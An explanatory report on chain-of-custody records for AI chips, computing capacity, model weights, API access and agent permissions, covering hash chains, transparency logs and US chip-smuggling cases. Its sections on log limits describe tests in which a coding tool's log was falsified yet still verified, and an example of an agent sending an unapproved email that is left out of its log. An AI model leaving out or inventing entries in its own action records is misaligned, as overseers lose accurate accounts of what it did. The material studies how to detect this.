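# Chain of custody for AI chips, computing capacity, model weights and agent permissions

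## What changes hands and what a custody record must contain

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held a thing, on what authority, in what condition, and who received it next. The term comes from criminal evidence, where police and prosecutors keep such a record for items such as a knife or a blood sample from the crime scene to the courtroom. Food suppliers, art historians and sports drug-testing bodies keep similar records.

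An AI system depends on things that pass from one party to another. A manufacturer sells chips, and a data-centre operator rents out computing time on them. A laboratory uses that time to train a model, which it then stores and copies. Other companies buy access to the model, and some of them let a software agent act in their name. A government that restricts chip exports, a laboratory that fears theft and a company that has to explain what its agent did all need to know who controlled what, and when.

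Custody here means control of a thing or a permission, and responsibility for what happens to it. The holder is the person, company or software agent that has custody at a given time. A hand-off is the moment when all or part of custody passes to the next holder, and a custody record is the entry made at that moment.

### The practice in criminal evidence

The *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the chain of custody as a chronological record of an item's transfer, handling and storage, from collection to final return or disposal. The report reflects the views of a committee of practitioners, not NIST's official position.

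In an example from StatPearls, an online medical reference, an investigating officer finds a blood-stained iron rod at a murder scene, packs it and hands it to a forensic analyst. The analyst takes fingerprints and blood from the rod, then passes the rod and the samples to a clerk, who locks them away and notes everyone who has had access. Each transfer adds a signature, a date and a time to the custody form. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency, tells evidence handlers to sign at the moment they take custody. StatPearls counts a sample as in custody only if an authorised person has it in a secured place, with no access for others and no opportunity to tamper. A sample that someone signed for and then left on an open bench would fail this test.

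Handbooks tend to describe harsher consequences for a gap in custody than American courts impose. StatPearls says that if the prosecution cannot prove who had the rod at a given time, the chain is broken and the defence may ask the court to annul the evidence. According to the NIJ, the court may exclude the evidence or give it less weight. A footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a cocaine case, adopts the view that gaps normally affect the weight of evidence and not its admissibility, and adds that the prosecution need not call everyone who handled an exhibit as a witness. An appeals-court opinion on FindLaw goes further in the government's favour by presuming that the police did not tamper with an exhibit in their custody unless something suggests otherwise.

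A gap in the custody record lets people challenge the item's integrity, but it does not automatically make the whole chain worthless. Somebody has to judge how much the gap matters, and in commerce there is often no judge to do this. The presumption in favour of the police also has no obvious counterpart for a reseller who would earn more by sending chips to a forbidden buyer.

### Six parts, two signatures

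A custody record needs six parts: the object, the giver, the receiver, the time, the state of the object, and the authority for the hand-off. The object needs an identifier that no similar object shares. The names of the giver and receiver should each be traceable to a real person or company. The state covers anything that could change unnoticed, such as physical weight, a count, a seal or the exact contents of a file. The authority is the order, contract, licence or approval that allowed the giver to hand over the object and the receiver to take it.

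The NIST committee arranges its minimum differently, under what, who, when, where and why. For a solid object, location fits under state. "Why" is close to authority but differs from it, because an analyst can have an excellent reason to take a sample without having permission. The committee deals with permission separately and wants a documented approval for every release, temporary or permanent. If the record omits the reason, a later reader will find it hard to see whether the approval covered what happened. Yet in the committee's survey of evidence handlers, which drew 1,443 responses, 96% said that their organisation recorded an item's movements and only 66% that it recorded the reason, the least common answer. These are the handlers' own reports, and nobody checked them against the forms.

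With all six parts in place, that reader can check the chain from the record alone. The receiver in each entry should be the giver in the next, the identifier should stay the same, and the state at each hand-off should match the state at the one before, unless an entry explains the change. If a bag of powder weighs 20 grams when a clerk signs for it and 17 grams when the laboratory does, then, barring a faulty scale, the loss happened while the clerk had the bag. If the form recorded only names and dates, nobody could tell from it who had the bag when the powder was lost.

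The receiver has to sign too, because a giver's entry proves little by itself. A clerk who lost or sold the bag could write that she delivered it on Tuesday, and the laboratory could only deny it. The receiver's signature establishes when responsibility moves. It also commits the receiver to the stated condition, so anyone who notices a torn seal has a strong reason to record it before signing. The NIJ describes the result as a "chain of receipts". The committee also requires the giver to verify the identity of the person taking the item and document that check.

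Two signatures make a custody record more reliable because the signers usually have different interests. But if a seller and a buyer both profit from a false destination, they can both sign a record that is complete but false. In *Melendez-Diaz*, the prosecution relied on sworn certificates from laboratory analysts, and the Court held that these could not replace testimony because the accused had a right to question the analysts. A signature identifies whom to question about an entry, but confirming that the entry is true takes other evidence.

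### Five objects that behave differently

This scheme works for exhibits because most of them are physical objects. Of the five things that pass along an AI supply chain, only the chip is physical.

A chip can be in only one place at a time, so the seller no longer has it after a sale, and a stock count will reveal a theft. Identifying a particular chip is harder. According to *Chain of Custody*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, some exhibits are distinctive enough to establish their own integrity, such as a hold-up note in purple crayon. But nobody can tell two chips of the same model apart by eye, so the record depends on its binding, which is the tie between a record and the thing it describes. For a chip, the binding may be a serial number or, better, a secret key inside the chip.

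Computing capacity is a service that the customer uses up as the operator supplies it. After an hour on a thousand chips, the customer has its results, but there is nothing left that anyone could seize, count or return. The chips stay in the operator's building throughout. If nobody recorded who had which machines on a given night, inspecting the machines a month later is unlikely to reveal it.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. A laboratory still has its weights after sending them to a partner or having them copied by a thief, so a stock count would find nothing wrong. Custody of weights therefore has to mean accounting for every copy, including backups and engineers' test copies. The handling of subsamples in evidence rooms is a partial precedent. The NIST committee wants a list and a location for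 every cutting or slide that a laboratory takes from an exhibit, and warns that a fault in the parent item's chain can make the subsamples inadmissible too. The precedent is only partial because taking a cutting removes material from the exhibit, whereas copying weights leaves the original intact. A borrower can also return the file and keep a copy, so the lender needs proof of deletion, which is much harder to supply than proof of delivery.

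API access is a permission. The customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers through an API (application programming interface), while the weights stay with the provider. The nearest equivalent in an evidence room is temporary release, in which an item goes out for a stated purpose and someone tracks when it is due back. An API provider does not have to wait for a return, because it can end access by refusing the next request. Withdrawing access before the permission expires is called revocation, and it does not take back answers the customer already has.

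An agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A person or company lets the agent use some of their own authority, which is called delegation. The scope of the delegation is the set of actions that the agent's credential allows. If the system permits it, the agent can delegate part of that authority to a second agent, and the second to a third, all within seconds. Each delegation is a hand-off, and the software may not record it unless somebody designed it to.

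### Ways of checking an entry

Five security terms recur wherever people try to make such records reliable.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. According to NIST's Secure Hash Standard, any change to the data will very probably change the hash, and finding two different messages with the same hash is computationally infeasible. A custody record can therefore use a hash to identify the exact contents of a weights file, regardless of its filename. Perfect copies have the same hash, so an investigator could use it to confirm that a leaked file is the laboratory's model, but not to determine which copy leaked.

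A digital signature ties a statement to a key. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* notes that the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, and that the signer cannot easily disown it later. These assurances hold only if the signer alone has the private key. Hashes and signatures can link a series of entries so that later edits can be detected, but they cannot correct an entry that was false when it was signed.

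Attestation is a signed statement by hardware or software about its own identity and state, which another party can check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, such as measurements of the code it has loaded. The verifier appraises that evidence under a set policy, often by comparing it with known good values. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. In one use case, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has passed this appraisal. Each layer of software in a device can measure the next before starting it, beginning with the read-only start-up code. The lowest layer has nothing beneath it to measure it, so the verifier needs another reason to rely on it, typically its maker's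 word. Birkholz and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's trustworthiness from someone's choice to trust it.

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the seller asks who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do with the goods or service. Documents can support the first two answers, but a check on the day of sale cannot settle the third because it concerns the future.

A bearer credential is a key or token that works for whoever presents it, including a thief. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies how to use such tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets a program access a person's account on another service without using that person's password. Each token represents a grant with a certain scope and duration, and the server should reject it once it has expired or the issuer has revoked it. Bearers do not have to prove that they hold a cryptographic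 key, so a server's log may show when a company's token was used but not who used it.

### An invented chain

This invented example shows the five objects in order. A maker sells servers full of AI chips to a data centre operator, which rents them to a laboratory. The laboratory trains a model, keeps a copy of the weights on the rented servers to run the model there, and sells access by API. A firm buys that access and builds an agent with permission to edit the firm's code repository, which holds its programs and their history.

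| Object | Giver | Receiver | Time | State | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Maker | Operator | Delivery | Chip models and serial numbers, seals intact | Sale contract, export licence if the law requires one |
| Computing capacity | Operator | Laboratory | Start and end of rental | Which servers, with what software | Rental contract |
| One copy of the weights | Laboratory | Operator, as keeper | Upload and deletion | Hash of the file, encrypted or not | The laboratory's approval to place a copy there |
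| API access | Laboratory | Firm | Issue and expiry of the key | Scope and usage limits | Terms of service |
| Permission to edit the repository | Firm | Agent | Start and end of the task | Which files the agent may change | Instruction from a named employee |

The operator sells computing capacity to the laboratory, and the laboratory sends its valuable model weights to the operator's building. The last two rows involve separate credentials. The laboratory can revoke the one that lets the firm's software call the model, but it has no control over the one that lets the agent change the firm's code.

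### Possession, responsibility and knowledge

Custody combines control with responsibility, but a party can have both without knowing how the object is being used. Three things can pass separately: possession, which is the practical ability to use an object or pass it on; legal responsibility, which determines who must answer for it; and knowledge of how the holder is using it.

Even with ordinary evidence, the person who holds an item, the person who knows what it is and the party obliged to account for it can all be different. In a drug-testing example that StatPearls retells, five people sign in turn for a urine sample. One officer seizes it, another drives it to the laboratory, a member of staff receives it, a scientist analyses it and a senior scientist confirms the result. The driver need not know what is in the sample, and the scientist who finds the banned substance may know nothing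 of the arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Melendez-Diaz* that the prosecution is obliged to establish the chain of custody, and this obligation applies even if no prosecutor handles the sample.

The separation is wider along the invented chain. The operator possesses the servers but may know very little about what the laboratory runs on them. The laboratory knows what it runs but owns none of the chips. After delivery, the maker no longer has the servers and cannot see how they are used, but it may still have legal duties if its licence restricts where they can go. The agent has a working permission and can leave the most detailed trace of what it did, but a court could not order it to pay damages, so its receipts are of little use without the name of the person or company behind it.

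An entry that reads "transferred to the operator" is too coarse because it does not record what the operator received. An operator that receives the weights gains possession of a copy and a duty to protect it, but no right to run the model. If the laboratory encrypted the file and kept the key, the operator cannot read the contents either. Similarly, if the agent deletes code it should have left alone, the laboratory may have the agent's requests to the model in its logs, while the firm has the repository's history and must answer to the customers who relied on the code. The operator, whose machines ran the model, may be unable to see either the logs or the history.

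## Keeping a record that shows tampering

Whoever keeps a custody record can usually edit it. A data-centre operator that has lost two servers could change the delivery entry from 100 to 98. A hash next to the entry would not reveal the change, because the operator could compute a new hash for the new text. Cryptographers solve part of the problem by making each hash depend on the one before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on records of AI agents' work, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's scheme for time-stamping documents.

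### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the program computes the hash of each entry as

h(t) = H(record(t), h(t−1))

where record(t) is the text of entry number t, h(t−1) is the hash of the entry before it, and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses an agreed starting value. The table shows three entries from the invented chain, with made-up hashes of four characters. A real hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64.

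| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maker delivers 100 servers to operator | 7c1e | b904 |
| 2 | Operator rents 60 servers to laboratory | 42fa | e6d3 |
| 3 | Laboratory places a copy of its weights with operator | 9d05 | 1a7b |

Suppose the operator changes 100 to 98 in entry 1. The hash of that entry becomes b904, but entry 2 still lists entry 1's hash as 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch. The operator can put b904 into entry 2, but this changes entry 2's own hash to e6d3, and now entry 3 contains the wrong hash for entry 2. If the operator corrects entry 3 too, the chain is consistent again, but it now ends in 1a7b instead of 9d05. Only someone who noted down 9d05 before the edit can tell that the history has changed.

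*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) applies the same construction to a model that keeps learning while in use. Each hash covers the current weights, the latest batch of training data and the previous hash. Nagaraj proves that changing any earlier state changes the last hash, unless someone can find two inputs with the same hash, so an outside checker needs to keep only the last hash. This outside copy also guards against a simpler form of tampering, deleting the latest entry. If the operator deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and only someone who knows of the hash 9d05 can tell that an entry is missing.

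### Merkle trees and public logs

To check one old entry against the last hash of a chain, a reader needs all the later records and has to recompute every hash in between. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, changes if any entry changes.

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, works through a tree with seven entries. To prove that the fourth entry is in the tree, the log's operator supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: that of the third entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last three. The reader hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final value equals the root, the entry is in the tree.

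The proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂ n hashes for n entries. A log with 1,000,000 entries needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash, so a billion entries need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. If the log had four entries yesterday and has seven today, a reader who kept yesterday's root needs only the combined hash of the three new entries. Hashing that together with yesterday's root should give today's root. The operator signs each root it publishes and so cannot later deny publishing it.

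Certificate transparency is the largest working example. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a key belongs to the bank's site. Hundreds of organisations can issue these certificates, and if one of them certifies the wrong key, an attacker can pose as the bank. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs that only accept additions. The log returns a signed receipt, a promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically up to 24 hours. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require receipts from at least two logs before they accept a certificate.

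Anyone may run a monitor, a program that downloads new log entries and looks for certificates that a site's owner did not order. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites the case against Symantec, a certificate authority whose rogue certificates turned up in the logs. The logs do not detect such certificates themselves, so a wrong certificate for a site that nobody monitors can go unnoticed in a public log.

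Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could record any kind of data. Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026), in *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, specify an interface for services of this type that hold supply-chain statements. The specification was still a draft in June 2026.

### What the record cannot show

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log entry after it was written, but not whether the entry was accurate to begin with. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on aider, a program that lets a model edit code. They added a hash chain to aider's log, then made aider falsify the log as it wrote it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This result follows from how hash chains work, but it shows that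 a verified log does not prove what happened.

A countersignature partly guards against false entries if the signer has inspected the object and has a different interest from the person who made the entry. Inspection, such as counting the servers, takes staff time and delays the hand-off. A receiver who signs without inspecting does little to confirm the entry.

Omissions are harder to find than alterations. Sequence numbers expose some omissions, because an auditor who sees entries 41 and 43 can ask for 42. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, numbers every entry, and its checking program reports gaps. But a sale that nobody entered never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. Numbering also requires a single counter for all entries, which can slow a busy system. It reveals business information too, since a customer with receipt 1,040 from March and receipt 1,900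 from April can work out how many entries the operator made in between.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures and hash chains on one party's own entries cannot close this gap. For example, an agent might send three emails in a month, all with a person's approval. Or it might also send a fourth without approval, which its software leaves out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on whether every email had approval, even though that is true only in the first case.

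A record kept by a second writer can separate the two cases. In Zhao's constructed example, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. Comparing them reveals the discrepancy but doesn't explain it, because a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account. Dai and colleagues tested the method by keeping a ledger outside the agent's software. In one set of runs, whose rules they had fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The method requires a second system, outside the first party's control, that every relevant action must pass through and that holds its own copy of sensitive data.

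The operator of a public log can also omit entries, by issuing a receipt and never adding the certificate. To catch this, Google collects some receipts from Chrome users who opt in, and its monitor checks that the logs added the certificates. Google also learns from the receipts which sites those users visited.

Even a log with no omissions may differ from one reader to the next. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* lists global consistency among the properties a transparency log is supposed to have, but consistency proofs link a new root only to roots that the same reader has already seen. A chip reseller could keep two logs, showing an export inspector the one that includes a certain sale and a bank the one that omits it. Each log would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users have to treat a log as a trusted third party.

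Readers can catch this by comparing the roots they have received, a practice called gossip. *Fortress* (2026) explores whether users could do this through their existing contacts with one another. Another approach uses independent witnesses. Each witness stores the last root it saw from each log, checks that the next root extends it, and then signs the new root. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, any two groups of three signers share at least one witness. Readers would therefore accept two conflicting roots only if some witness had signed both.

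In Treitz's formal analysis, certificate transparency identifies the guilty party only if the log is honest. Auditing receipts removed this assumption, but adding gossip did not. The analysis did not cover witnesses, which are not yet a routine service. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page describes a staging witness that the operator has load-tested to 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs, but the production version was still under construction in June 2026. In April, the TrustFabric team at transparency.dev was also still preparing its production witness. Witnesses are less independent if the log's operator pays for them.

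A log entry can also be true, present and the same for every reader, yet describe a different object from the one it is matched with. Swapping the serial-number labels on two servers breaks the binding between entry and server without changing the log. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between cryptography and AI, gives an example from photography. A user displays an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photographs the screen with a camera that signs its images. The signature is valid and a real camera took the photograph, but the scene never existed.

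Stronger bindings make such substitutions harder. A secret key inside a chip is harder to move than a label, but the maker has to install it, and the checker needs a way to query the chip and a reason to trust the maker. For a file, a hash is easy to compute, but any change to the file changes the hash. Converting a model's weights to a more compact number format therefore produces a new hash, even if the model behaves almost the same. Model signing, in which a developer signs such a hash, has the same limitation.

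### AuditWeave

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that keeps a hash chain for work done with AI. It is meant for a reviewer who wants to see the evidence behind a particular conclusion. The library records six types of event: a source document, a retrieval from it, a transformation of data, a model's output, a decision, and a person's sign-off. Each entry contains the event's position in the sequence, the previous event's hash, and links to the events it relied on. A reviewer can follow these links from a decision back to the source documents. If a document is confidential, its entry can contain a hash of the text instead of the text itself.

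On one processor core, recording took 22.42 microseconds per event over 10,000 events, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds for adding a plain entry to a list in memory. Few users would notice the difference, because a call to a model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. In a separate test, the time per event rose from about 27 microseconds in a log of 100 events to 39 in a log of 100,000, although Nakrani describes it as effectively constant. Verifying all 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, and these times are too short to be a good reason for not chaining a log.

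The tamper tests establish less. Nakrani's program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event, with 500 trials of each, and verification detected all 2,000 changes. Nakrani presents this as a check on the code, since the result follows from the design. The program never recomputed the rest of the chain after a change, as the operator with 98 servers would. AuditWeave does not defend against this on its own, and Nakrani lists publishing the last hash to an outside service as future work. Signatures by individual reviewers are also future work, so a sign-off currently names a reviewer without proving that she made it.

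### Recorded provenance and trust

Allen and colleagues argue that recording a model's origins and outputs on a blockchain, a shared log that many computers maintain, does not make the model trustworthy. They give four reasons. A record of the training data does not prove which data the developer used. Even knowing the exact data would not be enough to predict how the model behaves, because the training procedure and the computing environment also affect it. Training usually involves randomness, so it is infeasible to repeat it to check that it yields the same weights. And someone who has the weights still has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trained into the model.

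The same goes for a record of use. An entry may state that model X received question Y and gave answer Z, but it does not prove that X was the model that ran. Proving that takes special hardware or computationally heavy cryptography, and even then the proof would not show whether Z was a good answer. The survey comes from a blockchain research initiative with industry partners, a group with little incentive to understate what such records can do.

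This argument counts against some uses of AuditWeave more than against its design. Nakrani claims only that a reviewer can find the evidence recorded for a conclusion and check that nobody altered the entries, not that the conclusion is correct. But a buyer or regulator could easily take a ledger that verifies to prove more than that. The point about model X applies directly, because an AuditWeave entry for a model's output is only as reliable as the software that wrote it. Custody is a more modest goal than trustworthiness. A hash that both parties signed at the time is good evidence of which file a laboratory handed to an operator in March, whatever the model in the file turns out to do. Allen and colleagues likewise accept that a published hash of an openly available model lets users confirm that they have an unmodified copy.

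### Choices for whoever runs the log

An operator that keeps its own log pays little and controls who sees it. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), such a log may reveal tampering but does not remove the need to trust the operator. As a reasonable compromise, the operator can keep the log and regularly send its latest hash to outsiders, such as a time-stamping service or the other parties to the hand-offs. In the invented chain, the operator could send it to the maker and the laboratory, which would both have reason to object if the operator rewrote the log. An operator that sends the hash only once a day can still rewrite that day's entries until it sends the next hash.

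A public log takes more work. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, announced that in February 2026 it would close its logs that use the original 2013 design and continue with a newer design, because the old one had not scaled well enough. By then it was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in total in 2013. Few sellers of chips or computing capacity will have close to that volume, so they are more likely to object to the log being public than to its cost.

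A public log lets strangers find errors, but competitors and attackers can read it too. Certificate logs have revealed the names of sites that were otherwise hard to discover. A public log of chip sales would show rivals who buys what, and a log of weight copies would show thieves where to look. Checking an entry can also leak information, because a browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof reveals which site its user is visiting. Treitz found no browser that makes this check; the reasons are privacy and efficiency.

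Publishing only hashes helps keep entries confidential if outsiders cannot guess what the entries contain. If an entry consists of a customer's name and a number of servers, a rival can hash likely combinations until one matches. The program should therefore add a long random value to each entry before hashing it. The recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time.

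A log is useful only while people can still read it. On 6 January 2026, Roos announced in *Nessie 2025 and Yeti 2025 shutdown* (2026) that the certificate authority DigiCert would close two of its logs on 19 January. At the time, a volunteer was struggling with download limits while trying to copy one of them to an archive. The problem recurred in June, in Roos and Valsorda's thread *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* (2026). After a complaint that outsiders could not download the logs between the announcement and the closure, DigiCert postponed one shutdown and raised its download limit. Anyone who relies on another party's log should agree on a retention period in advance and keep their own receipts and proofs.

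Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so operators still have to choose what to record. For the second writer's record, Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the check needs and limiting access and retention.

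*aiAuthZ* describes a way to erase personal data from a log whose entries nobody may delete. The program stores the details in encrypted form and computes the chain from their hashes and the decisions made. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted details, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, and the row still shows that a decision was made and what the outcome was. If the operator has put a person's name in the part that the chain covers, it cannot remove the name later without breaking the chain.

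## Checking the buyer when chips are sold and shipped

Most records of a chip sale are ordinary trade documents, such as purchase orders and customs declarations. In recent smuggling cases, US prosecutors mostly accuse people of putting false statements in the original documents rather than altering them later. A hash chain would have preserved those statements exactly as written, so to catch them a seller has to check the buyer before the goods leave. The danger is diversion, which means passing controlled goods or capacity to someone other than the declared user.

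### The route and its documents

Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips do not make the chips themselves. A designer sends its plans to a foundry, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. A packager cuts up the wafers, joins the chips to their memory and tests them. A server maker builds the finished chips into machines and sells these directly or through a distributor, and a freight forwarder arranges transport to the end user. A typical sale through a distributor produces these documents:

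| Hand-off | Main documents | Who vouches for them |
|---|---|---|
| Designer to foundry | Production order, description of the chip | Designer |
| Foundry to packager | Delivery note, wafer count | Foundry |
| Packager to server maker | Test results, export classification | Packager for the tests, designer for the classification |
| Server maker to distributor | Purchase order, invoice, serial numbers | Distributor for the order, server maker for the rest |
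| Distributor to freight forwarder | End user's purchase order and end-user statement, packing list, export declaration | End user for the first two, distributor for the others |
| Freight forwarder to end user | Transport document, customs entry, delivery receipt | Carrier for the number of boxes, importer for their contents |

In an end-user statement, the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what, and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. The customs entry is the importer's declaration to the authorities at the destination. These documents can all match and still be wrong, because people copy details from one to the next. A freight forwarder normally collects closed boxes and relies on the exporter's packing list for their contents, and the importer's customs broker works from the same list. If the buyer named a false end user at the start, that name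 may appear in every later document.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's export classification code, the destination and the parties. In the US system, advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The code depends largely on total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the main threshold of 4,800. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a second threshold for performance density is meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many smaller chips. Anyone with the data sheet can check a classification, as long as the chip is correctly labelled.

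The rules allow the least trust at the start of the route, while server sellers have had more freedom to rely on what customers tell them. A due diligence rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), or BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on chips, requires foundries and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to overcome this presumption, which rely on approved designers, approved packagers, or "authorised" designers that meet set criteria. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, an authorised designer must agree to give the foundry information that the foundry then reports to BIS.

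### What a seller can check

Three US prosecutions show how checks on a buyer can fail. They have reached different stages, so they do not carry equal weight as evidence.

The Texas company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips and falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

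The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes the initial charges against four people in the Janford Realtor case. Prosecutors allege that the four used Janford, a Florida company, as a front to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the department, 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China, and law enforcement stopped two further exports.

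The owner of Earthmade Computer in California is under indictment. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he and others gave manufacturers false papers naming permitted users, then sent the servers on to China from Malaysia and Singapore.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported in December that five such prosecutions had together led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it linked few of these outcomes to a specific case. This report therefore treats the Janford and Earthmade accounts as allegations.

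**Ownership.** The seller looks up the buyer's owners in a company register, then their owners, up to the company at the top of the chain (the ultimate parent), and compares each name with government lists of restricted parties. This search would probably have raised little alarm about Hao Global, Janford or Earthmade, as all three were US companies whose owners lived in the United States. It shows who controls the buyer, but not whether the buyer is acting for a customer that has no stake in it. US law covers some of these purchases. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says that an existing licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent also applies when such a company buys the goods, directly or indirectly, and somebody else receives them.

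**Business and order.** The seller checks whether the order makes sense for the customer. Janford Realtor had no evident use for hundreds of data-centre chips, and the Department of Justice says the firm never took part in a real-estate transaction. The check would have been easy, but prosecutors allege that one supplier, the owner of an electronics company in Alabama, belonged to the conspiracy. A dishonest seller has no reason to make this check, and a company further up the route would have seen an electronics firm buying electronics. Fortune (2025) reports that the accused also ordered through a second US company, Earthmade. It was a computer business, so a large server order would have looked less odd from the start.

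**Delivery address.** Prosecutors say Earthmade ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that a packing list showed the servers going to Kuala Lumpur, and that soon afterwards an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. If so, the packing list correctly recorded the shipment to Kuala Lumpur but didn't cover the later one to China.

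A seller can also check whether the servers could run at the address. $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers at about $280,000 each, and they would need a building with a large power supply. A lease and an electricity contract are harder to fake than an end-user statement, although a buyer with a real data centre could still send the servers elsewhere.

A US delivery address poses a different problem, because a domestic sale needs no export licence. Prosecutors charged a New York businessman in the same investigation as Hsu. In their complaint against him, they allege that chips went first to US warehouses, where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan, and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. These allegations are not from Hsu's guilty plea.

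**Source of payment.** Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, and prosecutors allege that the Janford group received over $3.89 million. A supplier paid by Hao Global might not know where the money originated, since the payment would come from a company in Texas. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that some of Janford's suppliers received wire transfers from China, which may have given them a clearer warning.

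Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. This would be strange, because shipping companies normally earn money by carrying servers and have little reason to pay for them. Earthmade's bank was in a better position to notice than the server maker. Like the mail gateway in Zhao's example, a bank keeps a second record for its own purposes. But that record covers payments, not servers, so somebody has to connect the two. In this case, investigators connected them afterwards, using bank records and emails.

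### What C4ADS found in public records

Prosecutors can obtain emails and bank statements, but outsiders have to rely on public information. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records for signs that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China.

C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each, and were part of larger contracts that went through companies without credentials. In the trade data, C4ADS identified 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

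C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low, because it examined only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. The court cases support this, since the 50 shipments are worth less than 5% of what prosecutors attribute to Earthmade alone. A search of trade data can find a chip only if the customs form describes it well enough, so it would miss shipments under false descriptions, like Hao Global's. Nobody knows what share of smuggled chips is shipped under accurate descriptions, so the figures cannot be scaled up to a total.

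Still, the purchases count against Nvidia's claim that its controls track all sales of its chips, even older ones on secondary markets. A spokesman made the claim to reporters after the Janford arrests. If it were true, Nvidia should have been able to say how the universities' suppliers got their chips.

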